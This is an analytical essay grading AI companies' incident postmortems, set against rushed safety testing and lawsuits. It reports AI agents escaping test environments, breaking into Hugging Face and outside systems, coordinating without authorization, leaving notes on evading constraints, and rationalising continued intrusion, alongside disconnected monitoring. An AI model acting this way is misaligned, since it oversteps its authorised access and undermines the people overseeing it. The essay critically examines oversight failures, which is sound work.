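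The two documents also describe the missed warnings differently. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The corresponding sentence in the blog post of the same day uses "should have" instead. Both sentences mention the benefit of hindsight, and their claims about the early signals are otherwise nearly identical.

By writing "should have", the company admits that it fell short, whereas "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, which is true of almost any warning discovered afterward. The difference may be accidental, since different people probably worked on the two texts. But OpenAI also goes further elsewhere in the blog post, listing weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" among the contributors to the incident.

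| Document | Technical grade | Process grade |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | 4 | 1 |
| Blog post | 3 | 2 |

The technical report gets a 4 because outsiders have checked part of it. The developer of the compromised software worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws. The report gets a 1 for process because OpenAI names a missing check but never calls a decision wrong. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding and did not cover these tests. The blog post gets a 2 because it uses the phrase "should have".

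A score of 3 would require the reasons for continuing in June and restarting in July. OpenAI gives no reason for continuing. It partly explains the restart by writing that it had repairs in place and that its leaders didn't know about the messaging. The blog post contains the franker admission but omits the most awkward fact, the June 27 alert. That alert appears in the other document, which leaves out the admission.

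### What the promised rules imply

In its technical report, OpenAI promised to define which teams must respond to such incidents and to clarify "decision rights", including who can pause a run and who can approve restoring it. It repeated the promise about stopping and restarting runs in the blog post. "Clarify" is vague, but the listed decisions are specific, and two of them match the decisions at issue on June 27 and July 7. OpenAI will also list behaviors that employees must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. If this rule had been in force in May, the team that saw the messages would have had to report them.

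So the remedy test supports the inference that these risks had no clear owner. It doesn't show that OpenAI had no plan, because OpenAI describes the new rules as additions to an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. That plan may have covered strange model behavior on paper but left staff unsure whether security, safety or research should handle it. OpenAI comes close to saying this when it writes that such behavior doesn't always "fit neatly" into its usual incident categories.

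The test is weaker for OpenAI's other promises. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called the safeguards it announced on August 18 "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI was also preparing for its Astra model, so some of those safeguards may be unrelated to what was missing in July.

One new rule addresses hesitation by giving responders 30 minutes after the most severe alerts to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the usual default, under which a test runs until someone makes the case for stopping it. The June 27 alert was genuine, so the rule would have called for staff to pause the test if the alert counted as severe. It may not have, because OpenAI attached the rule to its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and the June alert came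 from an ordinary security tool.

OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring, if it had been running in July, would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. This would have been valuable, but the existing tools had alerted the security team two weeks before, so better monitoring helps only if the people it alerts respond differently.

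### How others read the accounts

Defenders of OpenAI point to how much it disclosed. Scientific American reported the view that some companies might not have been as forthcoming. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the company's pause in training part of a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Both comments came before the August 26 documents, which if anything strengthen the defense. Nobody outside the company could have known about the June 27 advice, and OpenAI could have omitted it from the technical report, as it did from the blog post.

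Critics are less persuaded by the emphasis on the models' capabilities. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI's Kai Chen accepted part of this criticism, telling Fried and Sabin that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected but that there were "also things internally that we can change and improve". California's attorney general has since sued over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

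In mid-August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, mentions concern that this would dilute oversight. It might, because sharing a duty among several groups can easily lead to no one taking responsibility for it. But the change could also help if the duties went to the people who run the tests, since they could act on risks that a separate team might see but have no power to address. The effect depends on who received the duties, which the August documents don't make clear.

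### The deferred review

OpenAI wrote in August that it was still examining the "process and operating practices" behind its response. It doesn't seem to have published the results by early December, though it hadn't explicitly promised to. It said the work would "inform additional improvements", which it could do without publishing the results.

The obvious places to look are the documents OpenAI published that autumn. Its September guidelines on safety cases call for operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents as well as technical safeguards, but they apply to future training. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, covers containment, attempts by OpenAI's own models to break out, and the return to training. EconoTimes' summary of *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers monitoring, safety reviews between stages and the handling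 of disclosures, but includes no findings about who knew what in May, June or July.

In the meantime, OpenAI responded faster to another incident. On September 20, a research model in training reached the public internet through a gap in its restrictions. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. In July, agents had been online for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests.

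The failed shutdown is a technical cause, but it doesn't by itself explain why no person ended the run sooner, since the August rule gave responders half an hour after a severe alert. Perhaps the alert didn't rank as severe, or nobody saw it because it was a Sunday. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) presents the incident as evidence that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient. The delay raises doubt about whether the new rules for people were sufficient either.

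OpenAI did explain what it had believed when it allowed the run. In its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company wrote that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was correct. This explanation comes closer to a process grade of 3 than anything in the August documents. A written safety case makes such an admission easier because the company has already recorded its reasons and only has to compare them with what happened.

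OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. By November it had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This still requires someone to give the order, which nobody did on June 27. But the system also pauses work automatically when a model reaches the internet, so for that one danger OpenAI no longer depends on an employee deciding that they are responsible for acting.

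OpenAI also lets any employee flag an incident for possible disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. This process is mostly about whether to tell the public. An employee who thinks a test should stop at once needs the decision rights promised in August.

### Who should have checked Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic began on July 23, two days after the announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, explains that the tests ran in environments belonging to an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt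 that they had no internet access, but they did, "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

This case doesn't strictly involve a missing owner, because neither company knew about the open connection. But Anthropic's records contained evidence of it. In all four runs of one test, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it had reached was real. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had an unread written warning for about three months.

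Finding it by chance would have been difficult. Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from high-risk tests, but doesn't give the sample's size. Six of the 141,006 runs it searched in July were involved in the incidents. A random 5% sample of those runs would have had about a one-in-four chance of including any of the six. It would have been far easier to check the connection before the first run by trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment.

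Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating internet access could have prevented the incidents, but it doesn't say whose job this was. "Misunderstanding" could mean at least two things. Irregular may have believed that internet access was allowed, which would mean the companies had failed to agree on what the test required. Or the companies may have agreed on the requirement but each believed that the other had checked it, leaving nobody responsible for the check.

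Irregular was better placed to check the connection, since the environment was its own. But Anthropic supplied the models, chose to run them without their usual safeguards, and told them something about the environment that it had apparently not verified. It also had the authority to stop everything, and did so on July 23. Anthropic therefore had the stronger duty. It could have let Irregular test the connection, but it should have asked for the result before starting.

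Anthropic partly accepts this. Citing blameless postmortem culture, it says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This wording is generous to its partner and commits Anthropic to the repairs, but it leaves out who had been responsible, which even a blameless account can include.

The July post scores a 3 for technical detail, since it gives dates and the number of runs affected, and a 1 for process, since it names the missing checks. The August 31 follow-up scores a 2 for process. In it, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense where it needed several. It also describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April and took about 150 product engineers away from their normal work, then adds: "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all". This is the closest Anthropic comes to explaining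 the missing check. The people responsible for hardening the company's systems had apparently not counted a partner's test environment as one of those systems.

But the same post no longer uses the word "misunderstanding." It attributes the incident to a "misconfiguration" in a third-party environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. A misunderstanding happens between people, so readers may wonder what each side had thought, which they are less likely to do when the cause is described as a wrong setting. Anthropic had used both words in July, so this probably wasn't a deliberate retreat, but the later account includes less about the people involved.

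In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that reading in a long alignment assessment. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic deserves credit for a correction that made its own models look worse. The assessment gets a 4 for technical detail because Anthropic also released the full transcript of the most worrying incident. It earns a 1 for process by naming a kind of test that Anthropic had never run.

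The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed. Anthropic first noticed it in August, about seven months later, while gathering transcripts that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had requested for an independent review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic's new rules for partners require an isolated environment without internet access by default, and state that "this configuration should be verified before every evaluation begins". This easily passes the remedy test. Such a check would have revealed the open connection, so we can infer that nobody had reliably performed one. Anthropic doesn't specify in that sentence who should verify the configuration. It presumably means the partner, since the rules are addressed to partners, but it doesn't say there whether it will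 ask to see the result. Two companies could therefore still each assume that the other had checked.

Having an owner doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Anthropic's training tasks have owners, and when automated monitors flag a task as faulty, a person has to judge it. The company found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It also says that by spring 2026 it was producing new training tasks faster than its systems could vet them.

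## Rushed schedules and skipped reviews

In the postmortems graded so far, Anthropic probably came closest to blaming haste when it said it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. But it didn't say that anyone had set a deadline. Schedule pressure here means that a fixed date shortens or removes a check that would otherwise have run.

The furniture shop wanted its new chatbot ready for the spring sale on March 5. Suppose its testers had planned to spend ten days checking refund answers against the policy, but the sale left them only two. To show that the deadline cut testing short, an outsider would need the original test plan, a record of the tests that ran, and evidence of who set the date and why. Without the plan, the outsider would know only that testing took two days, which may be enough for a small shop.

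Even so, the sale might not be a cause of the false refunds. The eight lost days matter only if the testers would have found the refund problem in that time. If they had planned to spend those days checking the chatbot's spelling, the sale shortened the testing but made no difference to the refunds.

### What the companies' accounts contain

In the process admissions graded so far, no company gives a launch date or a competitor as the reason for a weak check. OpenAI wrote that it launched the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because users liked it. It gave no reason for the fast rollout behind its December 2024 outage. xAI blamed the code for its faulty Grok update, although the update went live about two days before the company released Grok 4 and the team may have been rushed.

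The postmortems don't mention deadlines, so readers can't tell whether a release had none or the company left it out. Investigators of the Columbia accident could examine NASA's schedules for signs of pressure, but readers of a company's postmortem can't examine the company's schedules. Public information about deadlines at AI companies has come from employees, reporters and courts, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

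### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. In July, The Washington Post published an investigation into how the company had tested the model for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The tests were OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people told the reporters that members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained.

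A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, whom the company put forward as a representative but who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed". He called it "just not the best way to do it", but thought a week had been enough to complete the tests.

He also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April he had told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders that time would be tight. They had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs for a few weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leadership on such risks, that the group would have limited time to study the results.

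The party is less damning because OpenAI had a fallback and expected to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. OpenAI could also respond to a bad result by changing the model without moving the launch date. This arrangement is sensible, but it protects users only from faults that testers can find within a week and advisers can recognize in even less time.

The employees and the representative agreed on how long the testing took and that there was pressure, but disagreed on whether the testing was good enough. Even the unhappy employees had expected the model to pass. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

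The representative's explanation would have scored a 3 for process if OpenAI had published it as a postmortem, because it covers what the leaders knew and why they went ahead. But the model had passed its tests, so there was no obvious failure to write a postmortem about, and the public got the explanation only because employees had complained to a newspaper.

The reporters did not say how long OpenAI had originally planned to test GPT-4o, so "squeezed" could mean the team lost two days or two months of testing.

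### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was generally spending much less time on testing. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the company had once allowed months for safety tests and now allowed days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says the report drew on eight sources and adds that testers also had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares the new testing times, which were sometimes less than a week, with the six months OpenAI had spent on GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

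Eight sources are a lot for a story like this. But the comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because GPT-4 was a major new model and a modest update may need far less testing. Companies also get faster at tests they have run before. It would be better to compare the testing time OpenAI planned for a particular model in 2025 with the time its testers got.

The report also seems to conflict with Held's promise of the previous summer. If testers were getting only days in spring 2025, OpenAI either had not kept the promise or had kept it only for some tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework. That didn't answer the question of how long testers had, because the framework is a set of rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

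### What the lawsuits add

Since August 2025, plaintiffs have made stronger claims about GPT-4o in court. Press coverage of the lawsuits often fails to distinguish between allegations, testimony, and findings. An allegation is a claim in a complaint that the plaintiff has yet to prove. Testimony is evidence that a witness gives under oath. Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying, but they may also be honestly mistaken. A finding is what the court decides is true.

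In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Sam Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up from later in the year to May 13, 2024, after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

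This would supply nearly everything missing from the Post's article, including a planned length, a competitor and a person who set the date. However, the family's lawyers cite "reports" for the compressed schedule, and the Post's article, which they quote repeatedly, doesn't mention "months", a Google event or a decision by Altman to overrule anyone. The lawyers may have other sources, but the complaint doesn't identify any for these points. The Raines make all their claims about matters outside their own experience "upon information and belief", the usual legal wording for things a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

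The lawyers also quote William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, describing safety work as "rushed and not very solid", and place the remark just after the GPT-4o launch. Saunders had left OpenAI in February, three months before the launch, so his remark is evidence of a habit of rushing at the company but not a firsthand account of the week in question.

Two later complaints, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeat the story of the single week, the overruled safety team and the anonymous remark about the party. The remark comes from one employee who spoke to one newspaper, though someone who reads all three complaints could easily think that three families had confirmed the account independently.

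OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. It argued in its response that he had misused ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It also said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, a November 2025 news report. This is also a party's assertion, and the report doesn't describe what the testing involved.

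No court has yet decided between these versions. The Raine case is now part of a coordinated group, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Any of these cases could eventually force OpenAI to produce its original test plan for GPT-4o.

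### Releases without a review

A company can also skip a review altogether. The best-established example is from 2022, when Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose (2024) of The New York Times that he had heard the test used an early GPT-4 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users.

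Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, and that approval had come later. Kokotajlo's account was secondhand, so Microsoft's confirmation is stronger evidence than his original accusation. The first denial may have been an honest mistake in a very large company, but Microsoft probably would not have corrected it without the newspaper's article.

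It is less clear who was at fault. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. None of these reports mentions a deadline. Microsoft may have been in a hurry, or the people running the test may not have thought a small trial needed the board's approval.

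In an August 2024 letter to Altman, U.S. Congress members Warren and Trahan (2024) cited the India test and the GPT-4o launch. They asked for a detailed list of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, and a chart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. A postmortem with such a chart would come close to a process grade of 4.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the India test in spring 2026 at the trial of *Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. She said the model had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" as the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

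Murati's video testimony was more damaging. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, Murati said no. She now runs a competing company, but she was speaking under oath about a conversation she took part in, so her account is better evidence of who decided what than anything in the Raine complaint.

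Harrison Dupré doesn't name the model. It may have been GPT-4 Turbo, because Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released that model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. The lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit boards about this, and the expert said a board could not accept such conduct. Piedmont Exedra makes clear that the expert was assuming the lawyer's account was true, without confirming it.

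The trial did not establish whether Murati's account is accurate. The jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding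 what it can do. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January, large AI developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and violations can cost them millions of dollars.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required because, on its reading, they apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and said that experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. It also said the model had completed its full testing and governance process. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had also held back full API access and restricted the riskiest uses to vetted security professionals.

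Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks", though users can steer the model while it works, and it doesn't necessarily complete a long task independently. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for autonomous work, but this doesn't establish that the new model met OpenAI's threshold.

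The timing of OpenAI's explanation matters more. OpenAI published its reading of the rule in the safety report released with the model, so it had evidently noticed the problem before launch and did not invent the reading after the accusation. It could therefore have clarified the framework before releasing the model, as the Midas Project argued it should have. When a company settles the meaning of its own rule on launch day, the rule constrains it less than the public may have thought.

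Nolan reports no deadline for the model's release, and the critics did not allege one. People might still suspect a race, because OpenAI released the model on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Did short testing cause the harm?

| Case | What testers or reviewers lacked | What is missing from the evidence |
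|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | More than a week for catastrophic-risk tests | The planned length, and a fault that the lost time would have exposed |
| OpenAI's models, 2025 | Months of testing, reduced to days | Which models and tests, and any failure that followed |
| Bing in India, 2022 | A review before the test | A deadline, and a reason to think the board would have refused |
| The model in Murati's testimony | Possibly a review before release | The model's name, a deadline and any harm |
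| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Safeguards that may not have been required | A ruling on the rule's meaning, a deadline and any harm |

In the Indian case, the board approved the test afterward, so it might well have approved it beforehand. That isn't certain, because refusing a test before it starts is easier than condemning one that has already run. It is similarly unclear whether the extra time that OpenAI's executives reportedly refused employees for GPT-5.2 would have made a difference, since nobody has identified a fault it would have removed.

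Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame hasty testing of GPT-4o for harm to particular people. The Raine complaint makes this argument in detail. But the week of testing described in the Post was for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as enormous economic damage or severe harm to many people. Another month of tests on biological weapons would not have revealed how ChatGPT treats a suicidal teenager. The family also alleges that staff wanted more time for red teaming, which might have revealed it, but the complaint gives no source for that allegation.

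The family's own evidence suggests that the problem was the kind of test OpenAI used, not a lack of time. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. More time for single-question tests would not have revealed this weakness. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10,000 single questions and testers ask 1,000 a week. They have about a 10% chance of seeing it in one week and a 63% chance in ten. But if a fault appears only late in a long conversation, they won't see it no matter how many weeks they spend asking single questions.

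That is a missing test, in the terms used for launch gates. A deadline may still have contributed, because people in a hurry tend to run the tests they already have. To show that it did, the family would need evidence that someone at OpenAI proposed testing long conversations and dropped the idea for lack of time.

The family also blames the rules that OpenAI wrote for its models. Five days before the launch, OpenAI published guidance that ChatGPT should not "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health, but should also encourage the user to seek support. The lawyers attribute contradictions in this guidance to the rushed timeline, but elsewhere in the complaint they say OpenAI made the change intentionally, to keep users engaged. Both could be partly true, but if OpenAI chose the rule deliberately, it would probably have made the same choice with more time. In February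 2025, nine months after the launch, OpenAI revised its rules on self-harm again, and the family objects to that version too.

The model Adam used also differed somewhat from the one OpenAI had tested that week. He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o by the time he died, most recently in late March 2025. During the almost eleven months between the launch and his death, the May 2024 deadline no longer prevented OpenAI from testing long conversations.

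## Legal, commercial and career reasons for silence

None of the postmortems graded so far earns a 4 for process. Even the most candid ones, such as OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update, leave out who made the decision and what pressures they faced. A company might omit this on purpose, because an admission could help someone win a lawsuit, make customers nervous, or get the employee who wrote it into trouble.

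### Liability

The legal argument has three premises.

1. People harmed by an AI product can sue the company, and it helps them to prove that the company was careless.
2. An admission that the company knew of a warning and launched anyway is good evidence of carelessness, whereas a bug can happen to a careful company.
3. Companies or their lawyers foresee this and leave the warning out.

Carelessness in this sense is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose the furniture shop could have checked its chatbot's refund answers for $500, and false answers would cost customers $40,000. Before anyone complained, the head of product might sensibly have put the chance of false answers at 1%. The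 expected harm was then $400, so skipping the check was reasonable. After two support agents reported that the chatbot seemed generous, the chance might be 10% and the expected harm $4,000, so skipping the check was now negligent. Courts rarely do this calculation, but it shows why a warning the company knew about matters so much.

In California, where several families and users have sued OpenAI, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages must prove malice, oppression or fraud, which can include consciously disregarding people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff generally must also connect that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent. A postmortem with a process grade of 4 could supply much of this evidence.

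The Raine family's lawsuit shows how evidence of a decision can lead to a more serious allegation. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, says that OpenAI's own policy documents changed the family's legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The family's lawyers read those documents as proof that OpenAI had twice deliberately removed suicide safeguards.

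### Fixes, admissions and privilege

US courts treat a company's fixes and its admissions differently. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. Without the rule, companies might put off repairs for fear that the repairs would be used against them. A fix is also doubtful evidence of earlier fault. In 1869 an English judge rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before", and a careful company may improve its product after an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

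Jurors therefore may not apply the remedy test to a company's fixes, with some exceptions. For example, a plaintiff can bring up the fix if the company disputes that it was feasible.

Rule 407, however, covers remedial measures, not admissions. If the furniture shop announces that its finance team will approve every future release, the rule probably keeps a plaintiff from using the announcement to prove negligence, but it doesn't protect a statement that two agents had warned about the refunds. The ban on hearsay doesn't keep that statement out either, because a plaintiff can generally quote the opposing party's own words. Some federal courts have also declined to apply Rule 407 to a company's investigation of an accident, as opposed to the repairs that follow.

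This gives companies a reason to promise new process rules under "next steps" without admitting what was wrong with the old ones. Several of the postmortems fit this pattern. But a company that was merely embarrassed might write the same thing, so the pattern doesn't prove that lawyers influenced the wording.

The protection for fixes is also incomplete. California's Evidence Code has a similar rule, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't cover strict liability claims, where the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* makes both strict liability and negligence claims, so the lawyers who filed it may be able to use OpenAI's later fixes as evidence for the former but not the latter. Strict liability also makes it riskier to admit a bug, since the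 bug may be the defect.

Lawyers can protect the investigation itself through privilege, the right to keep certain communications out of court. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers to help them advise the company. A related rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. If the shop's lawyer interviewed the two agents, a plaintiff probably couldn't get the interview notes. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the plaintiff could still ask the agents under oath what they had reported.

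A company that publishes its lawyers' findings can lose legal protection for what it publishes, and sometimes for related material. It may therefore be safer to have engineers write a public account of the bug while lawyers examine the launch decisions in private.

There is good evidence that companies behave this way after data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, insurers and technical investigators. It found that lawyers often restricted who could see the investigators' findings, and sometimes told investigators to omit recommendations or not to write a final report. These were internal reports, not published postmortems, but AI companies face much the same rules.

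### Plaintiffs do quote postmortems

Lawyers have quoted OpenAI's posts about sycophancy in at least two lawsuits. In one, Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, says ChatGPT convinced him over three weeks in May 2025 that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), Brooks's lawyers quote OpenAI's explanation that its changes had "weakened the influence" of the reward signal that had held sycophancy in check, and use it to argue that OpenAI deliberately put user satisfaction ahead of safety. Their paragraph about the April update doesn't mention the expert testers, or that OpenAI had called the launch the wrong decision. The quotation comes from the technical part of the postmortem, but people choose reward signals, so a lawyer can use a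 technical explanation as evidence of a decision. This counts against the premise that technical causes are safe to disclose.

Lines's lawyers quote OpenAI's earlier, less detailed post of April 29, 2025, in which the company conceded that it had given too little thought to how people's conversations with the chatbot change as they keep using it. The lawyers present this as proof that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", although the company had admitted nearly the opposite.

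The dates are also a problem for both plaintiffs. Lines attempted suicide in late March 2025, about four weeks before the update the post describes. Brooks's conversations about mathematics took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. OpenAI could reasonably object that an admission about one version of a model proves little about another.

For Brooks, however, the timing could also make the admission more useful. A postmortem about a product still in use comes after some injuries and before others. After May 2, OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that its chatbot might flatter people too much. Rule 407 does not help OpenAI here, because it covers only measures taken after the injury in question.

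The most serious allegations about process in these lawsuits come from sources other than postmortems. Lines's lawyers take their account of the single week of testing from press reports, and other claims from testimony at the Musk trial. Fortune (2025) reported that lawyers in a separate case, about a man who killed his mother and himself, allege that OpenAI compressed its testing "over its safety team's objections". OpenAI's silence about these matters didn't keep them out of the complaints, but it may still help OpenAI at trial, because a newspaper article is usually hearsay and a plaintiff who relies on one will need a witness or a document.

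Lines's lawyers cite a California law that bars developers from claiming in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, so an unexpected bug remains easier to defend than an ignored warning.

### The states' demands on OpenAI

State governments were suing and investigating OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against the company and Sam Altman is dated June 1. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states had requested information on a wide range of topics and that OpenAI was cooperating.

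On August 3, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to Altman. They argued that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks", and such knowledge helps to prove negligence. They relied on press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

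The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve several kinds of records that bear directly on process causes:

- any internal review or investigation of the intrusion, and anything relating to public statements about it
- any concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for tests, including more human monitoring
- anything relating to employees who were involved or knew about it.

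They warned that a court could sanction OpenAI if it failed to preserve this material, and demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers. The request to preserve records about public statements presumably covers drafts of a postmortem. If so, investigators may ask for a frank paragraph even if its author deleted it before publication, although OpenAI could try to withhold drafts it had sent to its lawyers for advice.

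On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena as part of an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. A subpoena legally requires its recipient to hand over material, whereas the August 3 letter only asked OpenAI to keep it.

Fear of liability does not always silence companies. OpenAI released its technical report just two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with the most damaging part, that OpenAI had missed several warnings. OpenAI's blog post also used language a cautious lawyer would delete, saying that early signals "should have" led to a faster response.

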